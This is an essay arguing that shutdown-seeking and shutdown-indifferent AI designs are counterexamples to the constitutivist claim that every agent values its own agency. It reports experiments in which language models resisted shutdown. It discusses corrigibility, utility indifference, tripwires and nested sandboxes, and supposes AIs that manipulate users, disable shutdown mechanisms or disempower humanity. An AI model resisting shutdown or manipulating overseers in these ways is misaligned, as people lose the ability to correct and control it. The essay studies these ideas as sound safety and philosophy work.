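# Shutdown-Seeking and Shutdown-Indifferent Agents as Counterexamples to Constitutivism

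## The claim that every agent must value its own agency

Constitutivism is the view in moral philosophy that some norms or values bind every agent because they follow from what it is to be an agent. Some constitutivists hold that agency itself is one of these values, so anyone who acts must value being able to act. Researchers in AI safety have described agents that do not seem to fit this claim. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines how hard it is to design agents that competently pursue some other goal without preventing or causing their own shutdown.

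Philosophers have meant at least four different things by the claim that every agent must value its own agency. A machine that wants only to be switched off is a problem for some versions of the claim but not others.

### What constitutivists claim

An agent is a system that acts for purposes. Someone who walks to the shop for milk is an agent, but a carton that falls off the shelf is not. Some philosophers require only goal-directed behaviour for agency, while others also require the ability to weigh reasons. Most of an agent's goals are means to something else, as buying milk can be a means to making coffee. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake, and it need not be sensible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose sole final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

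Constitutivists want to explain how an obligation can bind someone who does not care about it. "You ought to leave now" applies to a person who wants to catch the 8.15 but not to a person who doesn't. Moral obligations do not seem to depend on what a person wants in this way. Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, traces the view to a standoff over this problem that began in the 1970s. If reasons must connect with an agent's own motives, as Bernard Williams argued, then a person with no suitable motive may have no reason not to murder. If reasons do not depend on motives, it is mysterious why they should motivate anybody, and J. L. Mackie thought a property with that power would be very odd. Constitutivists hope to avoid both problems by finding the source of the norm in a part of the agent's own activity that all agents share, so that anyone who acts takes on the commitment merely by acting.

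Constitutivists commonly compare agency to chess, whose rules and aim bind anyone who plays it. Someone who moves the pieces legally but isn't trying to win or even draw is not really playing. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) holds that an activity constitutively aims at a goal if every instance of the activity has that goal, and having it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. He adds a principle called Success, which holds that an aim sets a standard of success and so gives reasons for action. If moving the rook brings checkmate closer, the player has a reason to move it, whatever else she wants. She may have other reasons too, such as prolonging a pleasant game. A blunder is still a chess move, so it can be judged a bad one by the same standard.

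A father who plays chess to lose, so that his daughter can win, seems to be playing without aiming at checkmate. Katsafanas answers that the father is playing a variant, or a more complicated game in which a further aim overrules the usual one. That may be right about chess, but the answer is suspiciously easy to give. The same suspicion will apply to any constitutivist who replies that an agent indifferent to its own agency was never quite an agent.

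A more serious worry about the comparison is that one can decline to play chess. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) describes a player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but she should leave. The philosopher David Enoch has argued that agency is in the same position, since even if certain norms bind all agents, one can still ask why one should be an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that lacks whatever feature is supposed to generate the norms and is content without it. Enoch thinks that unless there is some independent reason to be an agent, the norms of agency have no more authority than the rules of a game.

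Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from games in two ways. First, it includes everything else one does, since playing chess and quitting chess are both actions. Second, it is closed under reflection. A chess player can step outside the game to ask whether to continue, but a person who asks whether to remain an agent is weighing reasons for action, and so is still exercising agency. A shmagent who argues with a philosopher is therefore exercising the agency it claims not to care about, while a shmagent that is outside agency raises no challenge.

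Silverstein partly accepts this but dislikes the word "inescapable", because agency is easy to escape and people do so every time they fall asleep. People can leave agency on purpose only by acting, but he finds this no more impressive than the fact that he can leave his office only by first doing something in it. He thinks agency differs from chess because someone who has given up chess can still sensibly ask what she has reason to do, while someone who has ceased to be an agent cannot, since only agents have reasons for action. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and argues that constitutivists do not need a reason to be an agent. The facts that make a ball spherical do not have to be spherical themselves, and similarly the facts that give agents their reasons need not include a reason to be an agent.

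This dispute is not settled, but it bears on shutdown because none of these defences relies on agents wanting to remain agents. Each concerns the authority of agency's norms over someone who is already acting, and Ferrero says explicitly that an agent may deliberately leave agency if she has a compelling reason.

### Four readings

The claim that every agent must value its own agency can be read modestly, as meaning that an agent must value the capacities its present purposes require, for as long as they require them. On this "means reading", a woman driving to the airport must care about staying awake at the wheel, but once she has parked, she can doze on the shuttle bus because her purpose no longer requires her to be awake.

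On the more demanding continuation reading, an agent must value its continued agency, meaning its being an agent in the future, as opposed to the capacities it needs to act now. A man who has no plans for his retirement but very much wants to be around for it values his continued agency in this sense.

On the worth reading, an agent must see itself as having worth as a chooser of ends. For example, someone whose colleagues swap her holiday weeks without asking might object even if the new weeks suit her just as well, because the choice was hers and she thinks that matters.

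On the standards reading, the standards of agency bind an agent whenever it acts, whatever it values, so the agent need not value its own agency. For example, a man who lies down for a nap wants to stop acting for an hour. If he first turns the radio up loud, he is still going about his nap badly, and his wish to stop acting does not excuse this.

The best-known constitutivists fall under different readings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, Gewirth holds that every agent must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods because successful action requires them, and he counts life as part of well-being. He thus begins close to the means reading and may end up needing the continuation reading. Christine Korsgaard holds that agents constitute themselves by acting on Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on principles one could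 will as universal law. She also holds that agents must value their own humanity, which is a form of the worth reading. David Velleman holds that all action aims at self-understanding, which supports the standards reading and leaves open what else an agent cares about.

The means reading is hard to deny, since an agent that wants some end and knows what it requires has a stake in having the means to it. But the continuation reading does not follow, as the airport driver shows, because her stake in being awake ends when the drive does. An agent whose purpose reaches far into the future will usually have reason to stay around to carry it out. That reason comes from the purpose, and an agent with a shorter purpose would not have it, so such cases do not support the continuation reading's claim about every agent.

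Even a lifelong purpose may not give an agent a reason to stay alive. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, draws on Williams's distinction between projects that give a person a reason to stay alive and projects she wants to carry on only if she stays alive. A purpose of the second kind is conditional. For example, many people do the crossword every morning for fifty years, but few would call it a reason to stay alive.

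It does not follow either that every agent must regard itself as having worth. A night watchman has to value his alertness because the warehouse needs watching, but he can still think of himself as a replaceable part, and he might gladly hand the job to a good alarm system. Getting from the value of his alertness to his own worth requires a further premise about why his ends matter. Korsgaard offers one in *Valuing Our Humanity*. On her account, valuing a person just means treating what she cares about or chooses as worth having, so a person who treats her own interests as mattering because they are hers already values herself. Most human beings may treat their interests this way, but the watchman's need to stay awake does not show that he does.

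The gap between the means reading and the standards reading is harder to see, because the means reading already sounds like a standard. As a description, it covers only what agents in fact care about. Deriving a norm from that requires something like Katsafanas's Success principle, which he admits is controversial because some philosophers deny that a murderer's aim gives him any reason to murder. If the means reading is instead taken as a norm, it yields one standard, that agents should care about the means to their ends. It does not yield self-understanding or the categorical imperative, or explain where any such standard gets its authority.

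A constitutivist who has established the standards reading still needs a separate argument for the continuation reading. Silverstein argues that the norms governing action often make it right to suspend one's agency, as when a patient chooses a general anaesthetic over a local one. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that all action aims at pleasure. People who pursue pleasure too deliberately tend to miss it, so an agent under that norm might do best to stop deliberating whenever it could. The norm would still have authority over the agent, because that authority rests on the agent's already being an agent, not on agency's being good.

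### What a counterexample has to do

The disputed claim is that, necessarily, every agent values its own agency. If *Ax* means "x is an agent" and *Vx* means "x values its own agency", in whichever sense of valuing is at issue, the claim is □∀x(*Ax* → *Vx*). Its denial is ◇∃x(*Ax* ∧ ¬*Vx*), meaning that there could be an agent that does not value its own agency.

A counterexample must therefore be an agent that does not value its own agency and is not mistaken in failing to value it. The second condition is needed because constitutivists mostly claim that acting commits an agent to a value, whether or not the agent notices. An agent that is indifferent to its own agency only because it is confused does not refute that claim.

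A proof that an agent could exist without valuing its own agency would refute the claim that every agent must value it, even if nobody has built such an agent. Several writers on AI make claims about which agents could exist. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, and he writes that placing final value on one's own survival is "not a necessary feature of artificial agents". Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised constructions and as physically possible systems. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, contrasts the claim that at least one possible agent has a given goal with "inevitabilist" theses, such as the thesis that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival as a final end.

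A describable design must also be coherent. Yudkowsky himself excludes self-contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A working system would be good evidence that its design is coherent. The system does not have to last long, because an agent that finishes its task in a minute and then stops was still an agent for that minute.

In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he deliberately leaves aside whether an agent with bizarre goals would be rational in some richer sense. A constitutivist who thinks that agency takes more than this skill can accept the thesis and still deny that every system it covers is an agent. The thesis makes a counterexample likely on an undemanding account of agency, but on a demanding account one must still show that the system in question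 is an agent.

Evidence about actual agents cannot establish that every agent must value its own agency. Nearly all the agents we have encountered try to preserve themselves, but we should expect this even if agency does not require it. Humans and other animals descend from creatures that survived. Bostrom also argues that an agent with almost any goal that extends into the future can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist, which would apply to machines as well. Similarly, every chess player was human for centuries, though the rules of chess did not require it. How common self-preservation is still matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to predict what a system will do.

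A constitutivist can reply to a plausible counterexample in three ways. One is to deny that the system is an agent. This can be a good reply if there are grounds for the stricter account of agency besides the wish to save the claim. Otherwise it resembles what Yudkowsky labels "No True Scotsman", in which someone redefines a term to exclude a counterexample. Katsafanas, himself a constitutivist, gives a similar warning: if the account of action assumes the conclusion, the argument is only as strong as the case for that assumption. A stricter account of agency also has the drawback that its norms bind fewer systems, and they might not bind a machine that plans, deceives and bargains.

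Another reply is that a shutdown-seeking agent does value its agency after all, because it may first have to reach the switch and needs its agency to get there. Ferrero makes this point about a person contemplating suicide, who is still exercising agency in weighing the reasons and would have to sustain it for as long as acting on any decision required. The point is fair, and it supports both the means reading and the standards reading. It doesn't support the continuation reading, because an agent can need its agency up to a certain moment without having any interest in keeping it afterwards, so the reply doesn't help a constitutivist who originally claimed that agents must value their continued agency.

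The remaining reply is to adopt a weaker reading of the claim. Some constitutivists, such as Ferrero and Silverstein, would lose little by this, because they never needed more than the standards reading. It would be a problem for anyone who wanted to draw conclusions from a stronger reading. If an agent need only value its capacities until its task is done, then an argument that every agent must claim a right to go on living needs a different premise.

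## An agent whose only final goal is to be shut down

An agent with almost any ordinary goal has some reason to avoid being switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark about a machine that has to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom treats survival as one case of his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims would be useful across a wide range of final goals and situations.

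*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) objects that this does not yet show that such agents will try to survive. An agent can have several goals, and survival may serve one of them while interfering with another, such as respecting what people want. The thesis gives even less support to constitutivism, since survival matters to the machine only as a means to getting the coffee.

Tests of language models are consistent with this. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply with a shutdown instruction, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned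 that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a better system, which should have led any agent that valued survival for its own sake to resist. The models may just have been following instructions, so the result is only weak evidence about what they value.

### The proposal

Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Most attempts to make AI safe by choosing its goals try to match those goals to human ones, which are hard to state. They instead suggest a goal that is easy to state, harmless and of no use to anyone, and then arranging the AI's surroundings so that it has to do something useful to be shut down. It doesn't matter to the agent who presses the button, just as a person can want to be dead without wanting to kill himself.

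In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer the AI access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. An AI that cannot break the code has to complete the tasks to be shut down. If it learns to break codes, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, and its developers discover that it had acquired a dangerous skill. In another example, the instructions for shutting down are on a website, so an AI that gets onto the internet will use its access to shut itself down. They call such arrangements tripwires.

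A shutdown-seeking agent would be of little use without barriers between it and its shutdown button. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, a 2024 paper, describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. Conitzer's version of the proposal has two sandboxes, or closed computing environments, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can escape it and reach the button just outside. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Conitzer considers giving the AI a second objective to pursue if it cannot reach the button. Conitzer also considers a variant in which shutdown is the AI's only goal and people promise to shut it down in return for work, and only this variant is a shutdown-seeking agent in the strict sense.

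Goldstein and Robinson propose training the agent by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They admit that it might come to care about pressing the button instead of being shut down, and disable the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and keeps running so that it can repeat them. This is a problem for engineers, who may not get the system they planned, but it matters less for the dispute about constitutivism, where a counterexample only has to be possible.

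### Less reason to make sure

Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown-seeking agent would also be less prone to what they call entrenchment. Suppose an AI values only making at least a thousand paperclips, never assigns zero probability to any possible event, and maximises expected utility, meaning the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. After making a thousand paperclips, it will still think there is a small chance that it miscounted. It can reduce that chance by counting again or making a million spares, and more effort will always have some value. It ends up competing with humanity for resources to become more certain that it has made a thousand paperclips.

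An agent that has shut down cannot do any of this, so any entrenchment would have to come before shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson add an argument from Descartes, who held that anyone who is thinking can be certain that he exists. An AI can falsely believe that it has made a thousand paperclips, but if shutdown means ceasing to exist, it cannot falsely believe that it has already shut down.

The argument is sound for beliefs about the present, but the agent can still be wrong about whether pressing the button will shut it down, or whether it will stay off afterwards. The argument also depends on how shutdown is defined. Goldstein and Robinson mention that designers could define it as computing use falling below some threshold, and an agent running just above the threshold could misread its use as being below it.

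Conitzer worries that, before shutting down, the agent might release other powerful AIs into the world to make sure that its shutdown had succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that fears it would get no second try if its first shutdown attempt failed, and so has a motive to disempower humanity first. They reply that people might well stop it from doing so, which usually makes a straightforward shutdown attempt more reliable, and that anyone who noticed the plan could let the agent shut down. This reply depends on the agent's chances of success, so it would fail for an agent powerful enough to expect to disempower humanity.

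### The objection that it would manipulate people

People tend to switch off machines that misbehave, so an agent that wants to be switched off has a motive to misbehave. Goldstein and Robinson trace this objection to *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues preferred an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. A shutdown-seeking agent might deceive or frighten its users. Even if it did no harm, they might have to shut it down so often that it never got anything done.

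Goldstein and Robinson treat the risk that an AI will misbehave to get itself shut down as a problem with the barriers. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, its designers can turn it off and build a new version that can reach shutdown more easily by drawing animals than by misbehaving. For example, they could shut the AI down slowly, cutting its computing power until it is still on but can no longer manipulate anyone. Goldstein and Robinson think the objection would be decisive only if no barriers could work, which they doubt anyone can easily show. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test the process, and then deploying AIs with other goals. That would avoid the manipulation of users but give up the tripwire.

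The reply is reasonable in the case of disturbing pictures, but it assumes that early failures will be mild enough to learn from. An agent that could do serious damage might choose to do it, since that is a good way to get people to shut it down. Conitzer says a guarantee of safety would require that, for every dangerous ability, there is a lesser one that is enough for the AI to reach the button. Developers would have to test an AI at that lesser level before building a stronger one. The AI would have to press the button at once, and the developers would then have to stop. Conitzer admits that these are strong assumptions.

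The objection that a shutdown-seeking AI might frighten its users into switching it off assumes that the AI can act for a purpose. To do this, the AI must predict how its users will react and choose its means accordingly. The objection therefore doesn't help a constitutivist who doubts that the goal is coherent.

### When continuing is worth the trouble

How much such an agent values continuing depends on how much continuing raises its chance of being shut down. Suppose that being off is worth 1 to it and staying on is worth 0. If it tries to stop now, it has a 0.7 probability of success and cannot try again if it fails. If it works for ten steps first, the probability rises to 0.95, perhaps because its users will then unlock the shutdown button. If there are no other considerations, trying now is worth 0.7 and working first is worth 0.95, so the agent keeps working. During those ten steps,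 it has reason to protect the abilities it needs for the job.

Now suppose that the agent discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies the value of being off by 0.95. The option of working first is then worth

0.95 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.57.

This is less than 0.7, so the agent stops now. It would have waited at most five steps for the better odds.

The agent has the same final goal and compares its options in the same way in both cases, but it values continuing only in the first, and only as a means to being shut down. The second result does not depend on the agent discounting the future, which a philosopher might object is irrational. If stopping now were certain to work, an agent that did not discount the future would still have nothing to gain by continuing.

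The rule against second tries gives the agent a reason to wait. Suppose it could try now and, if it failed, still do the ten steps of work and try again. Without discounting, trying at once would then give it a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985 chance of success, which is better than waiting. A designer who wants any work out of the agent therefore has reason to penalize failed attempts. Unfortunately, such penalties also give the agent a motive to prepare too thoroughly.

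In an odder case, preparation never stops helping. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment that gives a single reward when the agent first takes a certain action. The reward is 1 − 1/t if the agent acts at step t, so it gets nothing at step 1, a half at step 2 and two thirds at step 3. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, so no plan is best, and an agent that always waits gets nothing. The example does not mention shutdown, but if the reward is the chance of a successful shutdown, an agent that wants only to be shut down could prepare forever. The problem depends on waiting always being better, though. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the agent does best to act at step 5.

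### Whether the goal is consistent

Economists usually define a coherent expected utility maximiser by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms about preferences between gambles. An agent that cares only whether it ends up off prefers whichever gamble gives it the higher probability of being off. Suppose gambles A, B and C give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two gambles, which it can do by comparing their probabilities of shutdown. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, which holds because the agent ranks gambles by a number. Suppose A, B and C give shutdown probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B, and a 4/7 chance of A with a 3/7 chance of C also gives 0.6. Independence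 requires the agent to keep preferring A to B when each is mixed with a 50% chance of C. The mixtures give 0.55 and 0.4, so the agent still prefers the one with A.

The agent still satisfies the axioms if it discounts the future. Its outcomes are then "off at step 1", "off at step 2" and so on, each with its own value, and any agent that maximises the expected value of its outcomes satisfies the axioms.

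Thornley's work on shutdown also allows for a shutdown-seeking agent. One theorem, which Thorstad restates, concerns agents whose preferences are transitive and meet several further conditions. If such an agent prefers what it expects after the shutdown button is pressed to what it expects otherwise, it will reliably press the button. The theorem thus predicts what a shutdown-seeking agent will do, without any apparent contradiction.

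The axioms govern how preferences fit together, not what they are about, so an agent that cared only about the number of red buses in Leeds could satisfy them too. A constitutivist who wants to exclude the shutdown-seeking agent therefore needs a more demanding account of agency, perhaps one on which a goal that engineers installed does not count as the agent's own.

### Moving the rewards below zero

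In the worked example the agent gains something by being off, but an agent can also want to stop because being on is bad for it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show that a small change can turn an agent that avoids its own end into one that seeks it. They study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and a simpler variant that already knows how its environment works. At each step the agent acts and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. It chooses actions to maximise the expected discounted sum of its future rewards.

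The model has an unusual feature, which is that the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. If there are three possible percepts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no more percepts takes no more actions. In symbols, the probability of death after a history *h* and an action *a* is

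L(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σₑ ν(*e* | *h*, *a*),

where ν gives the probability of each percept *e*.

A dead agent collects no further rewards, so death adds zero to its total. Martin and colleagues prove that every plan has the same value as it would if death were a state that the agent could never leave and that gave a reward of 0 forever. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than death, so an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that means certain death, provided that some alternative is worth more than zero. If rewards are instead negative, between −1 and 0, death is better than any alternative and the agent will take that action.

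Suppose that one plan gives an agent a reward of 0.8 per step, another gives 0.5, and death has a value of 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the plans give −0.2 and −0.5. The first plan is still better than the second, but death is now the best option instead of the worst. Adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but it does here because death stays at 0 while everything else shifts. If the designer had modelled death as a state with its own reward, and lowered that reward by 1 too, the agent would still avoid death.

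The same effect occurs in agents that programmers have built. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a "termination bias" in agents whose rewards are always negative. These agents end an episode as soon as they can to avoid further negative rewards. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test environment in which an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode early. The agent should stay in the version where every reward is +1 and leave in the version where every reward is −1.

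This counts against the idea that valuing survival is part of being an agent. The agent that avoids death and the agent that seeks it are equally able to predict and plan, and they rank the ways of staying alive in the same order. If agency itself made an agent value survival, subtracting 1 from its rewards should not remove that value while leaving the rest of the agent intact.

A defender could correctly reply that the subtraction changes what the agent wants, since a life with a reward of −0.2 per step is worse for this agent than no life at all. But then the agent's attitude to survival depends on what it expects its life to contain. Even the agent that avoids death does so for the sake of future rewards. If those were all exactly 0, it would have no reason to prefer living to dying.

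Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. It might represent ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. If they are right, AIXI's doubts about the next percept are not an attitude to death. The result about rewards doesn't depend on this interpretation, because it also holds when the designer explicitly models death as a state with reward 0.

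### Stopping for now, for good, or over and over

Permanent shutdown ends an agent's continued agency, but temporary shutdown does not, and an agent that wants a temporary shutdown may also care a great deal about waking up. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that such an agent might set up defences before switching off so that nobody could permanently disable it in the meantime. It would have more reason to do this if it also had another goal to return to, such as making paperclips.

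They think that an agent seeking permanent shutdown would have less reason to take precautions. Commenters on *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, an online post with a similar proposal, argue the reverse. People can switch a machine back on, so an agent that wants to stay off for good has a reason to prevent them, at worst by killing them. The commenters have a point, because the 0.7 in the worked example would have to be the chance that such an agent stops and is never restarted, and it might work hard to raise that chance. It would then be planning for a time when it hopes to be off, which makes it a clear case of an agent that does not value its continued agency.

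An agent might instead want to be shut down once, without caring what happens afterwards. If someone restarts it and it remembers the shutdown, it has already got what it wanted and has no further goal to pursue. Its goal is compatible with continued agency but gives the agent no reason to want it, which is enough for a counterexample to the continuation reading.

An agent that wants to be shut down as many times as possible is different, because it must be turned back on before it can be shut down again. Goldstein and Robinson warn that training might produce this goal by accident. Such an agent always values its continued agency, though only as a means to more shutdowns. It is therefore a poor counterexample to a constitutivist who claims only that agents must value their continued agency in some way.

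Game-playing programs show how easy it is to confuse these goals. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a half-joking blog post that proposes making AIs want to die, mentions a program that died on purpose in *Bubble Bobble* because dying returned it to its starting position. The same program paused *Tetris* indefinitely to avoid losing. Neither behavior is evidence that the program aimed to stop being an agent.

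A further difficulty is that the same program can run on many machines at once. If each run is a separate agent, then shutting down one run permanently ends that agent, even if others continue. But an AI might regard itself as identical with all its copies. Goldstein and Robinson consider this especially dangerous, since such an AI might try to destroy the world to make sure that every copy was off. Its goal would be much harder to achieve, but still coherent.

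Conitzer adds that an AI that cares only about ending its own run might still delay its shutdown to help similar AIs shut down. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If the AI helps the others, that is good evidence that AIs like it will help it shut down, so it would still be delaying for the sake of its own shutdown.

Goldstein and Robinson also mention an AI that thinks it ceases to exist whenever it changes. Such an AI might think a small update to its software would achieve its goal of being shut down. If it were right that change ends an agent's existence, no agent would survive its next change, and a requirement to value one's continued agency would require agents to value something they cannot have.

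## Agents that are indifferent to being shut down

A shutdown-indifferent agent has an ordinary goal, such as collecting coins or making paperclips, and its designers want it to be neutral about shutdown while it pursues that goal. A shutdown-seeking agent, by contrast, cares only about being shut down, so its designers have to bargain with it to get any work done. Designers have tried to create indifference by making shutdown exactly as good for the agent as carrying on. More recently, they have tried to build agents that have no preference between longer and shorter lives, even when one of the two is improved.

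### Making shutdown worth as much as continuing

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) describes a person who is ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. This is little protection against a clever AI, which would first take control of the explosives or the person. An AI that did not care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to do so. One could try to make the AI value its destruction as much as a successful rebellion, but this requires knowing how much it values rebellion, and anyone who knew that would do better to set the value of rebellion to zero.

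Armstrong instead takes the missing value from the AI's own utility function, which assigns a number to each way the world could go. He considers all the possible worlds that share a history up to some chance event. He adjusts the utility of each world where the event happens by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where it does not. He proves that, until the event, its probability does not affect the agent's decisions.

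Soares and colleagues apply this idea to a shutdown button. Their agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, for its ordinary work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. Simply switching from one to the other does not work, because the two cases will rarely be worth the same. If shutdown is worth less, the agent will give something up to keep the button unpressed. If shutdown is worth more, the agent will give something up to get the button pressed, as a shutdown-seeking agent would. The remedy is a correction term, *f*:

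U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + *f*(*a*) if somebody does,

where *a* is the agent's first action and

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*].

E stands for expected value, so the correction is the difference between what the agent can expect from carrying on after action *a* and what it can expect from shutting down after the same action. Suppose it can choose between two actions with these values:

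| Action | Value if it stays on | Value if shut down | Correction | Corrected value if shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 1 | 13 | 14 |

Without the correction, the best action depends on the probability *p* that someone presses the button. A is worth 10 − 8*p* and B is worth 14 − 13*p*, so the agent chooses B if *p* is below 0.8 and A if it is above. After choosing B, it would give up anything less than 13 to prevent a press that was otherwise certain. With the correction, A is worth 10 and B is worth 14 whatever *p* is, so the agent chooses B and has nothing to gain from interfering with the button. If someone presses it, the agent shuts down as U_S requires, because the correction is fixed by then and no longer affects its choice.

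The correction can also make the agent prefer unsafe designs. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Safe software is worth 10 if the agent stays on and 2 if it is shut down. Unsafe software is slightly quicker to write, so it is worth 10.01 if the agent stays on, but −1,000 if it is shut down with the machines still running. The correction for the unsafe software is 1,010.01, which cancels the disaster, so the agent prefers the unsafe software by 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not sacrifice any of its normal goal, however little, to make sure that the systems it builds obey shutdown commands.

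Their other example involves a coin. The agent gets 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected value of an unpressed button would be 10. The correction would make a pressed button worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. Although the agent does not care how likely a press is, it cares which events a press is correlated with.

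Armstrong had recommended using an event whose probability the agent cannot change, such as a quantum measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, suggest making the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent cannot manipulate that hypothetical outcome, but they admit the method does not suit people who want to control the agent through actual events, such as a button press.

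### Indifferent or compensated

Soares and colleagues describe part of the correction as a bonus that compensates the agent for what it would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button. This makes it sound as if the agent values continuing and has been compensated for the loss. Similarly, a householder with full fire insurance may not mind, financially, whether her house burns down, but she insured it because she valued it.

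The comparison is misleading, though. The householder valued her house before she bought the policy and would start worrying again if the policy lapsed. The agent's 13 units are part of the function by which it ranks outcomes, which is all it maximises, and not something it receives when someone presses the button after action B. Removing the correction would change the agent's preferences, and there is no reason to think the new ones are what it really wanted all along.

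Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another way to get the same behaviour. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. An agent that is certain the coin cannot land heads will do the same. They call this effective disbelief. Similarly, Soares and colleagues prove that their agent chooses its first action exactly as an agent with the normal goal would if it believed nobody would press the button. We therefore can't tell from the agent's behaviour before a press whether it is indifferent to the button or believes nobody will press it.

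Indifference is the better description, since the agent's beliefs about the button are accurate and it would give up nothing to change the odds. But it is indifferent only to the button, because the correction applies only when someone presses it. The correction would not apply if a flood destroyed the agent's computer, so the agent has the usual reason to keep the computer dry. An agent that is neutral about one way of being stopped and avoids all the others is a poor counterexample to the continuation reading, which says that an agent must value its continued agency. The designers could broaden the correction to cover floods, but the agent would then have more opportunities to arrange to be stopped when it gets bad news, as it does with the coin.

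### Why exact indifference is fragile

Thornley proves three theorems about why neutrality is hard to achieve. The first implies that a shutdown-seeking agent will press its button, and that an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and does not care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button.

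The second theorem shows that useful agents will usually have a preference one way or the other. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, do not depend on what other options are available, and are complete, so that any lack of preference is exact indifference. If such an agent is indifferent between two options, even a slight improvement to one makes it prefer that one. Thornley considers an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other thirty or more, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

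According to the third theorem, even a minimally patient agent will sometimes give something up now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will give up more. Suppose that an agent that discovers four facts today is indifferent between discovering three tomorrow and being shut down tomorrow. If it is patient, it may prefer three facts today and five tomorrow to four today and three tomorrow. By transitivity, it then also prefers three today and five tomorrow to four today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to stay on.

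The correction term avoids the second theorem by restoring the tie when the value of staying on changes. If action B becomes worth 15 instead of 14 when the agent stays on, the correction rises from 13 to 14 and the two cases are equal again. The value of shutdown therefore depends on what else the agent could have done, which violates the theorem's condition about other options.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would go badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes will not want to defy the request. Thornley doubts that developers could train a strong and general enough aversion to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad may be right that many agents would comply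 anyway, but an agent that stops because it was asked to may still care a good deal about continuing, so such obedience does little to settle whether agents must value their agency.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

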